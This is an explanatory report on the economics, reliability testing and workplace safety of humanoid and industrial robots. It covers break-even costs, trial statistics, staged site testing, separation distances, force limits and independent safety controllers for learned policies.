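Suppose a purchased Digit costs $20 an hour over two shifts and matches a person's pace while it is moving. Twice an hour it drops a tote or loses its place, and a worker who costs $30 an hour spends three minutes fixing the problem. Those six minutes add $3 in wages and leave the robot only 54 minutes of work in each hour. An hour of robot work then costs ($20 + $3) ÷ 0.9, or about $25.60, and break-even rises from 2,670 to 3,330 hours.

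With six interventions an hour, the colleague spends 18 minutes on the robot. An hour of robot work then costs ($20 + $9) ÷ 0.7, or about $41, which is more than the wage. With ten interventions an hour, the robot produces half an hour of work and takes up half an hour of someone's time, so it saves no money however little it costs.

Those figures assume that help arrives immediately. If the colleague needs ten minutes to get there, the robot loses 13 minutes each time instead of three. Two interventions an hour then leave it 34 productive minutes, and an hour's work costs about $41, the same as with six interventions and immediate help. A site with one robot and nobody nearby may do worse than a site with twenty robots and a full-time attendant, even if the robots are identical. Remote rescue by teleoperation shortens the wait, but the remote operator's wage counts as a supervision cost.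 An operator who earns $30 an hour and looks after ten robots adds $3 an hour to the cost of each.

Buyers should count stoppages only once. Relative output measured over a whole shift already reflects the time lost, so the buyer only needs to add the helper's wages. If the seller measured output only while the robot was running, the buyer must also deduct the time lost to stoppages.

### Why published figures run from $2 to more than $35

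Minevich cites figures of $2 an hour from Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from JPMorgan, and more than $35 from reports on early industrial deployments.

The $2 hourly figure is Roland Berger's projection for an advanced humanoid that costs $20,000 to $30,000, the firm's price range for 2035. Its press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), refers to "running costs" at some point in the future, although the title uses the word "labor". According to Minevich, the $2 covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not buying or leasing the machine. Rojas also includes depreciation, which is hard to reconcile with excluding the purchase.

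Including the robot's purchase price raises the hourly cost less than critics suggest, provided the 2035 price is right. A $25,000 robot that works 4,000 hours a year for five years adds $1.25 an hour, for a total of $3.25. At today's $200,000 it adds $10. The $2 an hour allowed for running costs also looks optimistic next to Agility's figures. Sankar reports that Agility spends about $15,000 a year on software and maintenance for each robot, or $3.75 an hour on two shifts, and charges a buyer $36,000 a year, or $9 an hour. Roland Berger's own study gives further reasons for caution, since it finds that critical parts such as joint motor units must become 50% to 90% cheaper, and that software and the wider ecosystem trail the hardware by three to five years.

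JPMorgan's $10 to $12 an hour is close to what Minevich calculates for a $90,000 robot. Over five years at 2,000 hours a year, the hardware costs $9 an hour, and maintenance and other expenses bring the total to around $12. At 1,000 hours a year, the hardware alone costs $18 an hour. If JPMorgan's figure is for one robot, an hour of one person's work would cost $20 to $24, because JPMorgan estimates that it takes two humanoids to do one worker's job.

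OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans* reports that in August 2025 Morgan Stanley assumed the reverse ratio, expecting one humanoid at $5 an hour to replace two workers at $25 an hour each. At that ratio, a robot does an hour of human work for $2.50, compared with $10 at JPMorgan's ratio. The fourfold gap comes entirely from how much work each bank assumes a robot does relative to a person, and there are too few public measurements of humanoids at work to settle it. JPMorgan's ratio fits today's robots better, given how slowly Figure's machine folds towels, but both ratios are assumptions rather than measurements that a buyer can use for a particular task.

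Minevich associates the figures above $35 with low utilisation and a lot of human supervision. Those figures are in line with Agility's prices on a single shift.

Nearly everyone who publishes these numbers has a commercial interest in the subject. Agility sells robots, Roland Berger sells advice to industrial companies, and the banks serve investors. Morgan Stanley's estimate appeared in a note on Tesla. Sankar is a venture investor, as is Navin Chaddha, whose article with Minevich argues for start-ups that sell finished work instead of machines. Agility's filing is more credible than the other sources where its prices imply that the robot costs more than a worker on one shift, because a seller has no reason to exaggerate what its product costs.

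### Wages, shifts, machine price and resale

Agility's $30 benchmark is higher than many warehouses pay. Sankar starts from the median American wage for people who move goods by hand, $18.38 an hour in May 2025, and adds taxes and benefits or a staffing agency's markup to reach $24 to $28. Factories pay more. Live in the Future cites official data showing that American production workers in manufacturing earned an average of $30.27 an hour in June 2026, or roughly $40 with a third added for taxes and benefits. It also quotes the German statistics office's figure of €49.50, or about $54, for an hour of manufacturing labour. That average probably includes engineers and managers, so the people who load machines are likely to cost less.

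The table shows break-even hours per year at Agility's prices. The last column assumes that two robots match one worker.

| Workplace | Worker's cost per hour | Buying | Renting | Buying, two robots per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American warehouse | $26 | 3,080 | 4,120 | 6,150 |
| Agility's benchmark | $30 | 2,670 | 3,570 | 5,330 |
| American factory | $40 | 2,000 | 2,680 | 4,000 |
| German factory | $54 | 1,480 | 1,980 | 2,960 |

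If it works at half a person's pace, the same robot at the same price needs two full shifts a day to compete with workers in a German factory and three in an American warehouse. Even running all 8,760 hours of the year, a purchased Digit costs at least $9.13 an hour, so it can't compete in places where a worker costs less than that.

The number of shifts a robot works depends on the site. Many factories run two or three. Restaurants have short peaks at mealtimes, and care homes are staffed day and night, but most of the work comes when residents get up, eat and go to bed. A robot in either place could be available for 20 hours a day and have work for only five. Five hours a day is about 1,800 hours a year, at which a purchased Digit would cost $44 an hour before adjusting for relative output.

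In the next table, machine price and resale value have a smaller effect than hours. The base case is a Digit bought for one site, with equal output and a $30 wage.

| Change | Yearly cost | Cost per hour, one shift | Cost per hour, two shifts | Break-even hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: $200,000 robot, five years, no resale | $80,000 | $40 | $20 | 2,670 |
| Buyer borrows the purchase price and deployment fee at 8% | $91,100 | $46 | $23 | 3,040 |
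| Robot lasts only three years | $109,300 | $55 | $27 | 3,640 |
| Robot costs $100,000, or resells for $100,000 after five years | $60,000 | $30 | $15 | 2,000 |
| Robot is free | $40,000 | $20 | $10 | 1,330 |

Ignoring interest, reselling a robot for half its purchase price saves as much as halving that price. For now, a buyer should count a humanoid's resale value as zero, because Sankar finds no second-hand market for first-generation models. Dealers can quote resale prices for ordinary industrial arms because factories have bought and sold them for decades.

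The last row shows that even if Agility gave the robot away, deployment, software and maintenance would still cost $20 an hour on one shift. This limits how much cheaper hardware can lower the hourly cost in any forecast.

### The case that the cost will fall

Optimists accept most of this arithmetic but expect the numbers to become more favourable. Bank of America analysts argue that ageing workforces, labour shortages, rising wages and high staff turnover will make humanoids attractive before they match human ability, according to Fortune (2026). By the formula, a robot that works at half a worker's pace is worthwhile once it costs less than half the worker's hourly wage to run. The saving is larger where turnover is high, because the employer also spends less on recruiting and training replacements.

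Two trends could get it there. The first is cheaper machines. Live in the Future relies on Goldman Sachs's finding that the cost of a humanoid fell 40% between 2023 and 2024, and on Bank of America's expectation that the decline will continue. Three more years of 40% declines would bring a $200,000 robot down to about $43,000. Agility's targets are similar. Sankar reports that the parts for one Digit cost about $150,000 at launch, and that Agility expects them to cost $75,000 once it builds 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year.

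The second is better software, which can raise the output of a robot the customer already owns. A machine that starts at half a worker's pace may be well above that by the end of its five years. Going from half a worker's pace to the full pace halves the cost of each worker-hour of output, even if the robot's price stays the same. Recent progress with unfamiliar homes and objects makes some improvement very likely, though a robot that learns to do more tasks doesn't necessarily get faster.

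These trends will reach customers only if, among other conditions, enough of them buy at today's prices to fund the higher production that lowers those prices. Parts for the first 1,000 robots come to $150 million at launch cost, and Agility must spend that before most of the revenue arrives, because rentals pay back slowly. Its target of 10,000 robots a year also exceeds the total number of full-size humanoids the IFR counted worldwide in 2025.

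Cheaper parts will lower the price of robot work only if makers also pass the savings on. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst said the subscription is meant to charge "an amount comparable to the cost of human labor", according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). A price tied to wages does not fall when parts get cheaper. At $8,500 a month, Agility's margin on a rented robot over five years, before overheads, is $295,000 with $150,000 of parts. With $30,000 of parts it would be $415,000, and the customer would save nothing. Competition from the many humanoid makers, including low-cost Chinese ones, will probably force the price down in time, but a buyer can't assume that price will fall together with cost.

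Finally, the price of software and maintenance has to fall along with the robot's. Suppose Agility cuts the cost of parts to $30,000 per robot and keeps its present markup of one third, so that a Digit sells for $40,000. If the deployment fee and the $36,000 annual charge stay the same, the robot costs $48,000 a year. At half a worker's pace, it does the equivalent of an hour of human work for $48 on one shift or $24 on two. If the annual charge also fell to the $15,000 that the service costs Agility, those figures would fall to $27 and $13.50, and the robot would cost less than a $30 hourly wage even on a single shift.

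A robot working one shift at half a worker's pace replaces $30,000 of labour a year at Agility's benchmark, but Agility charges $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, so the robot would lose money even if the hardware were free. The research firm IDTechEx, which models high, medium and low utilisation separately, reaches a similar view. ITWeb quotes it as saying that lower cost is necessary for adoption but not sufficient. For a site with one shift, higher output and a cheaper service contract will matter more than the next cut in the robot's price.

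## Testing whether a robot is reliable enough

The hourly cost of robot work depends heavily on how often the robot fails and how long someone takes to fix each failure. A buyer can't look these numbers up because they vary with the objects, the station and the people nearby. Someone has to measure them on the real task, which takes far more attempts than a sales visit allows.

### Four measures

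- Success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- Cycle time is the time from the start of one item to the start of the next, including retries.
- Time between interventions is the robot's running time divided by the number of times a person had to step in.
- Availability is the share of planned hours in which the robot is able to work: the time between interventions, divided by that time plus the time a restart takes.

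A robot that runs for two hours between interventions and takes ten minutes to restart is available 92% of the time (120 ÷ 130). If each restart takes half an hour, availability falls to 80%.

The time between interventions depends on a robot's success rate and its pace of work. At 72 parts an hour, the pace of Figure's robots at BMW, a 99% success rate means a failure every 83 minutes, and a 99.9% success rate means one every 14 hours.

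All four measures depend on what the tester counts as success or failure. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over as it put it down. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. They recommend writing the criterion down beforehand and having someone else do the scoring, because a second person notices gaps in the wording.

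Speed figures can also leave out time that a buyer has to pay for. The hourly rate in *WARP-RM* (2026), a study of shirt folding, includes four minutes for every failed fold but not the time a person spends resetting the table between attempts. *Habilis-β* (2026) tests a box-packing humanoid more strictly, counting every timeout as an intervention.

### Why a demonstration shows little

Errors compound even in tasks much shorter than the 61-action dishwasher run. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 90% of the time (0.99^10). Reaching 99% for the whole task requires 99.9% on each step. If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once, the success rate rises from 99% to 99.99% for each step and to 99.9% for the whole task. This assumes that the second try is independent of the first, which is often wrong. A robot that missed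 a part because of a reflection will probably miss it again.

A short run of successes is weak evidence too. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding five times in a row, so a company that films several takes will soon have one with no failures.

The person giving a demonstration chooses where the objects start. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular simulated test in which a robot arm picks up a named object. In six of the test's ten tasks, the object starts in the same place in every trial. Two models each succeeded about 98% of the time. When the researchers shifted the object by 4 to 12 centimetres, to places where a third model could still do the task, one model's success rate fell to 89.5% and the other's to 22.1%. The simplest check at a demonstration is therefore to ask to move the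 objects.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a robot makes no mistakes in n trials. If its true success rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be pⁿ. A tester can claim a rate of at least p with 95% confidence once that chance is no more than 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln p

| Claim | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 5 hours |
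| 99.9% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 99.99% | about 29,960 | 500 hours |

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to 473 trials, and two raise it to 628. The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate, so each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as many trials. The same rule applies to running time, so 24 hours without an intervention support a claim that the robot averages at least eight hours between interventions.

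Most tests do see failures, so the tester needs an interval around the measured rate. The Wilson interval is a common choice because it behaves well with few trials and with rates near 100%. For a measured rate r in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
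| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

Researchers usually test a robot about twenty times, which is too few trials to distinguish one that fails 30% of the time from one that fails 3% of the time. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 well-known papers on learned policies and found that most ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and none gave a confidence interval.

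These formulas also assume that trials are independent. Three hundred picks in one afternoon share the same light, batch of parts and operator, so they carry less information than three hundred picks over two weeks. The formula gives an interval of 52% to 61% for Figure's 56% result in unfamiliar homes, but the real interval is wider because the 420 trials took place in only 30 homes.

### Comparing two robots fairly

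Comparing the success rates of two robots is harder than measuring the success rate of one. To distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, a tester needs about 356 trials of each robot, assuming the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and 80% chance of detecting a real one. Small samples can easily mislead. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies at flipping and serving a pancake. One succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and the other in 11 of 17, and they calculated an 11% chance that the second was actually better.

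The starting position can affect the success rate more than the choice of policy does. Two shirt-folding policies succeeded every time from three starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If the better policy had been tested only from the fourth position and the other only from the first three, the worse policy would have scored higher.

Testers can compare two policies fairly by running both from the same start, in random order, without telling the scorer which is which. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) ran every policy once from a given start before moving to the next start, so that changes in light, wear and the operator's attention would affect all the policies about equally. A buyer can use this method unchanged to compare two suppliers, or last month's software with this month's.

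Recording how long a robot takes, as well as whether it succeeds, lets testers compare policies with fewer runs. Arkhangelskiy compared the time policies took on every item, and could tell the policies apart in two of three closely matched pairs with 25 to 30 runs of each policy per object. He estimates that a pass-or-fail comparison would need 600 to 1,500 paired runs to detect a gap of five percentage points.

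### How researchers test learned policies

The Toyota Research Institute, where most of Kress-Gazit's co-authors worked, has followed this advice on a large scale. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), its LBM team ran 1,800 blind trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. The team ran 50 trials of each real-robot task for every policy and condition. Before each run, the evaluator rearranged the table until it matched an image overlaid on the camera view.

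The team tested whether training on many tasks first makes a policy better at a single one, and found that it does. On 16 simulated tasks, the broadly trained policy was clearly better than a specialist policy on three under familiar conditions, and on ten after the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. Testing only under familiar conditions would have missed most of the difference.

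Two details of this work give buyers reason to be cautious about high success rates. A second group rechecked about 27% of the real runs and disagreed with the first score 2.3% of the time. That is more than the 1% failure rate of a robot that is supposed to succeed 99% of the time, so a test at that level needs video or a sensor to confirm each placement. The team also found a mistake in its training code after the trials, and did not repeat the real runs because of the cost.

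*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the testing over seven universities. For each comparison, a central server assigned an evaluator two unnamed policies. The evaluator set up any scene and task they liked, ran the policies one after the other and recorded which did better. The researchers ranked seven policies from 612 such comparisons. To check the ranking, they scored all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in all, and found that the ranking was more accurate than one from the usual method of 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best policy is reliable enough to use.

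Arkhangelskiy's benchmark comes closer to answering a buyer's question because it compares robots with a person. It tests four publicly available robot control policies on moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another with the same arm. A person steered that arm in 396 of the about 990 runs. The best policy took roughly seven times as long per item as the person steering the arm, and someone working by hand would have been faster still. The operator made a safety stop in 2% of runs with one policy and 18.6% with another. Four reasonable ways of scoring the same runs ranked three different policies first.

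*Roboclock* (2026) shows a similar weakness in plain success rates. It tested six general AI models on timed tasks with a real arm, ten attempts at each. On two of the six tasks, every successful attempt took more than four times the standard human time, but a plain success rate would have counted those attempts as good.

Simulation is much cheaper, so Toyota's team could run 200 trials per task there. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends simulated tests that deliberately disturb the scene. It also recommends SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scores researchers have checked against real robots. Simulated results don't always match real ones, though. Toyota's team expected simulation to be easier, but two tasks went better in reality. In one of them, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator's time limit probably cut off slow runs that would have succeeded.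 Simulation is a good way to weed out weak policies and find the conditions that make a strong one fail, but it can't replace trials at the site.

### Testing at a site, stage by stage

A sensible order is a bench test, a supervised pilot, an acceptance test and then monitored operation.

| Stage | Conditions | Question | Reason to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test | A copy of the station, with the buyer's own objects | Can the robot do the task at all? | It succeeds in most attempts and the failures look fixable |
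| Supervised pilot | The real station, with a person beside it | What goes wrong, and how often? | New kinds of failure have stopped appearing |
| Acceptance test | The real station, ordinary staff, software frozen | Does it meet the figures in the contract? | It passes a test whose length and pass mark both sides fixed beforehand |
| Monitored operation | Normal work, with a log of every stop | Is it still as good as it was? | None: this stage lasts as long as the robot does |

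Public accounts of the early stages of deployment are rare. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes those stages at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile and push it into a box beside the product, low enough for the lid to close flat. The team first built a copy of the station in a laboratory and recorded about 900 demonstrations there. It found that the robot could not reliably shake the contents to the bottom of the bag, as a person would, so it relied on gravity instead.

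The team then had about two weeks on the factory floor. They added light panels to keep the lighting constant and fixtures to hold the box and bin in place. The first round used fewer bags, with the contents already settled, and later rounds removed these simplifications. The policy had to succeed at least 70% of the time before the team moved to the next round.

The final results fell short of the team's hopes. The paper doesn't state the overall success rate, but its breakdown of failures implies at least 13 in each of two full-difficulty trials of about 30 bags, or a success rate of at most about 57%. In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. The team traced many failures to cameras with a poor view, which better mounting might fix. A 70% success rate is a reasonable threshold for continuing an experiment, but it is far too low for production, where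 a person would have to correct three boxes in ten.

A longer acceptance test that allows a few failures is fairer to both buyer and seller than a short one that allows none. Suppose the buyer of a robot for the sheet-metal station requires a 99.5% success rate. By the formula, 598 parts without a failure would show this, which takes a little over eight hours. But a robot with a true rate of 99.9% would fail that test 45% of the time through bad luck. If the test instead runs 1,550 parts and allows up to three failures, the buyer is just as well protected and the 99.9% robot passes 93% of the time. This takes about 22 hours, or three shifts, so it also covers different staff and lighting.

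The contract should also specify who may help the robot during the test. If the seller's engineer straightens racks for it, the results will partly reflect the engineer's work. Large buyers already make deployment conditional on testing. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that GXO's four-year plan depends on successful trials.

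In monitored operation, the robot often raises the alarm itself, and a poor alarm can be worse than none. *RESCUE* (2026) includes an alarm that goes off when the robot has made no progress for a while. Acting on it led to about one more reset for every 12 completed tasks than leaving the robot alone, probably because it interrupted robots that would have recovered. A site should therefore log what each alarm led to and whether the robot needed help.

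### When earlier results stop counting

A test result applies to the particular policy, setup and objects tested. Changes that would hardly matter to a person can greatly alter a policy's success rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, they ran it again from the same starting positions and it failed all eight times. Arkhangelskiy found that one policy's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same side or opposite sides.

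New packaging and new lighting affect a learned policy in the same way, by making the camera images unlike those it trained on. This is why the Siemens team brought its own lights. A site that can't control daylight should test in the morning, in the afternoon and after dark.

Problems caused by software updates are harder to notice because nothing visible changes. The usual way to teach a robot to handle a new product is to train its policy further on new examples, which can damage skills it already had. Ide and colleagues tested this in simulation with Physical Intelligence's π0.5. On one task, the updated policy still succeeded 100% of the time from the standard starting positions, but its success rate with the object elsewhere fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Success at those other positions fell in all 21 combinations of task and training method they tried. Most of these updates would still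 have passed the original test, which used only the standard positions.

Changes that involve no training can also affect reliability. When Ide and colleagues let the same policy carry out 10 planned movements before looking again, instead of 50, its success rate rose from 85.7% to 98.2% on the standard positions and from 40.2% to 89.5% on the others. With another model, adding two irrelevant words to the instruction cut the success rate by 76 percentage points. An update can therefore greatly improve a robot's performance, make it much worse, or improve it on one product and make it much worse on another.

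The first signs of trouble are usually in the log. Interventions cluster around one product, shift or time of day, or the cycle time creeps up because the robot needs more retries, while the success rate still looks fine. After a known change, a site can test the robot right away rather than waiting for these signs. It can run the same 60 starting positions, including awkward ones, after every update and stop the rollout if three or more trials fail. A robot that still succeeds 99% of the time has only about a 2% chance of failing this test, while one that has dropped to 90% has about a 95% chance. At one trial a minute, the test takes an hour.

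An hour-long check won't reveal a fall in the success rate from 99% to 98%. At 72 parts an hour, that fall means about 12 failures in an eight-hour shift instead of 6, a difference that will be clear from the log within a few days. Buyers should also insist on the right to delay an update and to return to the previous version, because a check is of little use if the seller has already updated every robot.

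### How reliable is reliable enough

The success rate a workplace needs depends on how many attempts the robot makes and how many failures the workplace can tolerate. The figures below are illustrative.

| Job | Attempts | Tolerable failures | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading sheet metal | 576 a shift | One a shift | 99.8% |
| Filling bowls at lunchtime | 200 a lunch | Two a lunch | 99% |
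| Carrying linen in a care home | 40 trips a day | Two a day | 95% |
| Lifting residents out of bed or a chair | 80 a day | One in ten years | 99.9997% |

A busy factory needs a high success rate even when each failure costs little, because a stopped station can hold up the line behind it. A kitchen can tolerate more failures as long as the staff notice them. They can send back an underfilled bowl, but nuts in the wrong bowl may reach a customer with an allergy. The success rate must be far higher for tasks where failures go unnoticed than for tasks where they stop the robot, so a buyer should count the two kinds of failure separately. The linen cart can fail often because the load is harmless and a carer can push it the rest of the way.

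No site can test for the reliability in the last row, least of all on its residents. To show with 95% confidence that lifts fail no more than once in ten years, the home would need about 30 years of lifts without a failure. Evidence has to come from large fleets and trials with weighted dummies, and the robot has to be designed so that a failed lift lowers the person gently. Injury risk needs separate analysis, because a robot can complete every task and still hurt someone.

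### What companies publish

Much less evidence comes from the field than from laboratories. The most detailed public targets come from an 11-month pilot at BMW's Spartanburg plant, where two Figure robots worked ten-hour weekday shifts (Assembly Magazine, 2025). Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists targets of loading all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and having no interventions in a shift, but gives no achieved rate beside either.

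At 72 parts an hour and three parts a cycle, the robots completed about 240 cycles in a ten-hour shift. At exactly 99%, the first target, two or three of those cycles would go wrong, so a robot could meet the second target only by correcting its own mistakes or by doing much better than 99%. Assembly Magazine quotes BMW as saying publicly that humanoids "can safely perform precise, repetitive work steps", but the quoted statement does not include how often a person helped.

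Physical Intelligence has published more reliability data than most robotics companies. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), the company reported that a laundry robot from its partner Weave Robotics ran without help 92% of the time at a cleaner's, and that a warehouse robot from another partner, Ultra, packed 165 items an hour with minimal intervention. At 92%, the laundry robot needs almost five minutes of human help an hour. The percentage doesn't show whether that help comes in one long intervention or twenty short ones, which would keep a worker near the machine. Physical Intelligence also counts interventions per load of laundry, a measure buyers can use directly, and says that adding Weave's own data to the early stage of training halved that number.

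Most other figures are totals. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the box-unloading robot Stretch, announced that its fleet had unloaded 50 million boxes and now handles about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). The total is strong evidence that customers keep using the robot, but it doesn't show whether staff step in once per thousand boxes, which would be 800 times a week, or once per hundred thousand, which would be 8.

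Two recent trials in China show the value of detailed reporting. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes six AGIBOT humanoids that worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store and handled 1,730 tasks between them. Four finished the shift, one couldn't manage shelf-stocking, and one walked out of the store after meeting a full rubbish bin it couldn't get round. Six robots is a small sample, and the confidence interval for the share that finish runs from 30% to 90%, but anyone planning a similar store now knows two things to test. In the same week, the electronics company Xiaomi reported that two humanoids had worked an eight-hour factory shift with no malfunctions, but it declined to say how many parts they had sorted. Neely advises asking a vendor for its exception log, which records how often the robot stops, what it does then, and who notices. A vendor with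 robots in regular service should have such a log, and a refusal to show it is a good reason to make the pilot longer.

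## Making a robot safe to work near people

A robot that loads every part correctly can still injure a worker who reaches in to straighten one. Engineers assess the danger of the whole job, not just the robot. A slow, padded arm may be safe holding a bread roll but dangerous holding a carving knife. According to IDEC, a supplier of automation equipment, only an application can count as "collaborative", meaning fit for people to share its space, under the current standard for industrial robots. The application includes the robot, its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment.

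### Assessing the risk

A risk assessment starts by listing the hazards of normal work, cleaning, repairs, jams and foreseeable misuse. The assessor rates each hazard by how bad the injury could be and how likely it is. Likelihood depends on how often people come near, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether a person could get out of the way in time.

The assessor then picks a protective measure. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, the first choice is to design the hazard out, the second is to guard against it, and the last is to rely on warnings and training for what remains. Training comes last because people forget it when they are tired or in a hurry, whereas a rounded edge still protects them. Someone then checks the measure on the installed machine and rates the risk again. If the risk is still too high, the assessor adds another measure.

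For an arm that loads sheet metal, like the one considered earlier, part of the assessment might look like this. The ratings are illustrative.

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood without protection | Protective measure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm strikes someone who walks in | Death or broken bones | High: people bring racks every hour | Fence, with a gate switch that stops the arm | Open the gate at full speed and time the stop |
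| Arm restarts while someone frees a stuck part | Death or crushing | Medium: parts jam most days | Everyone who enters locks the power off with their own padlock | Try to start the arm with a lock in place |
| Gripper drops a sheet when the power fails | Deep cuts, broken foot | Low | Gripper that stays clamped without power | Cut the power while it holds a sheet |
| Fixture closes on a hand | Crushed fingers | Medium | Fixture that can't close while the gate is open | Open the gate and press the button |

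A fence does little about the restart hazard, because the person freeing the part has a good reason to be inside it.

### Fences, stops and distance

A fence lets the robot run at full speed, but it takes up floor space and prevents people and robots from working together. A light curtain (a row of infrared beams) can replace a section of fence where parts have to pass through, and stop the robot when something breaks a beam.

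A robot's controller can stop the arm by cutting the power at once and letting the brakes clamp, or by slowing the arm under power and then cutting the power. It can also hold the arm still with the motors live while a separate circuit monitors the arm for movement, which lets a worker step in, place a part and step out without a restart. A stop is safety-rated if its circuits meet a set standard of reliability, usually through two independent channels, so that one fault can't disable it. Performance Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

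Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors in place of the fence. A laser scanner tracks how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance S is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + d_s + allowances

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot takes to stop and d_s the distance it travels while stopping. Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop:

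- The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m before it starts to brake.
- The robot covers another 0.2 m while braking.

The total is 1.1 metres before allowances. The largest allowance is usually for reach, because a scanner near the floor detects a person's legs when their arm may already be stretched forward. Adding a typical 0.85 metres for reach and 0.1 metres for measurement errors brings the distance to 2.05 metres.

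The next table changes one thing at a time and assumes equally hard braking in every row.

| Case | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|
| Robot at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s | 1.10 m |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s | 0.58 m |
| Robot at 2 m/s | 2.44 m |
| Robot at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.5 s | 2.14 m |

Slow sensing adds nearly as much to the space a robot needs as high speed does. When the robot moves at 1 m/s, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance it must keep from people, so a camera system that needs half a second to recognise a person is a poor replacement for a laser scanner.

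The clearance a robot needs also affects the cost of its work. In a kitchen with an aisle just over a metre wide, a robot that needs two metres of clearance would stop whenever a cook walked past. If someone passes every two minutes and each stop lasts ten seconds, the robot loses about 8% of its working time. A buyer won't see that loss in a demonstration in an empty room.

### Limits on force and pressure

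A robot working within arm's reach of people can't keep a safe distance from them, so any contact has to be gentle. ISO first set limits for this contact in a specification called ISO/TS 15066. The limits vary by body part and cover both force and pressure, because a narrow edge does more harm than a flat pad at the same force. A robot may press on a trapped chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and may briefly strike it with twice that force. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, and designers should prevent contact with the head wherever they reasonably can.

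A force limit translates into a speed limit through a simple model, in which the body acts as a mass behind a spring:

v = F ÷ √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

The specification gives the chest a stiffness k of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kilograms. With F at 280 newtons, an arm with 5 kilograms of moving mass may hit the chest at up to 0.84 m/s, and one with 10 kilograms at up to 0.63 m/s. A humanoid with 60 kilograms of moving mass reaches the limit at 0.36 m/s, about a quarter of normal walking pace. Padding that makes contact four times softer doubles the permitted speed, but a humanoid that walks as fast as the people around it must still avoid bumping into them.

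These limits come from tests of when healthy adults start to feel pain. Frail people's skin and bones are injured more easily, so a care home needs lower limits.

### Robots that fall when they stop

All of these measures end with the robot stopping, which is safe for an arm bolted to the floor, but a robot on two legs needs power to stay upright. ISO calls this "actively controlled stability", a term that also covers robots that balance on wheels.

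If a robot 1.7 metres tall tips over like a uniform pole, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h, and it can land on someone up to 1.7 metres away. Adding the 1.1 metres from the earlier example gives 2.8 metres, close to the three metres that Brooks advises people to keep from a full-size humanoid.

In an emergency, a legged robot does better to crouch under control and then cut its own power. The crouch takes time, and a walking person covers more than three metres in two seconds, so the robot has to begin early. Crouching also depends on the battery, joints and balance software, any of which might have caused the emergency. A heavy wheeled base stays upright without power, which gives buyers with flat floors another reason to prefer wheels.

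### Safety around a learned policy

Engineers can't check a learned policy line by line, and testing can't make up for that. Showing statistically that a robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about three million hours without such a failure, or some 340 years for a single robot running continuously. A software update may restart the count.

Engineers therefore assume the policy could fail at any time and use a separate, simple system for safety. The policy outputs a movement, and a conventional controller with its own sensors checks speed, position and force against fixed limits, slowing or stopping the robot if it exceeds them. An inspector can fully check a rule as simple as "stop if anyone is within 2.05 metres". In the risk assessment, engineers assume the policy could send the arm anywhere within reach at the highest speed the controller permits.

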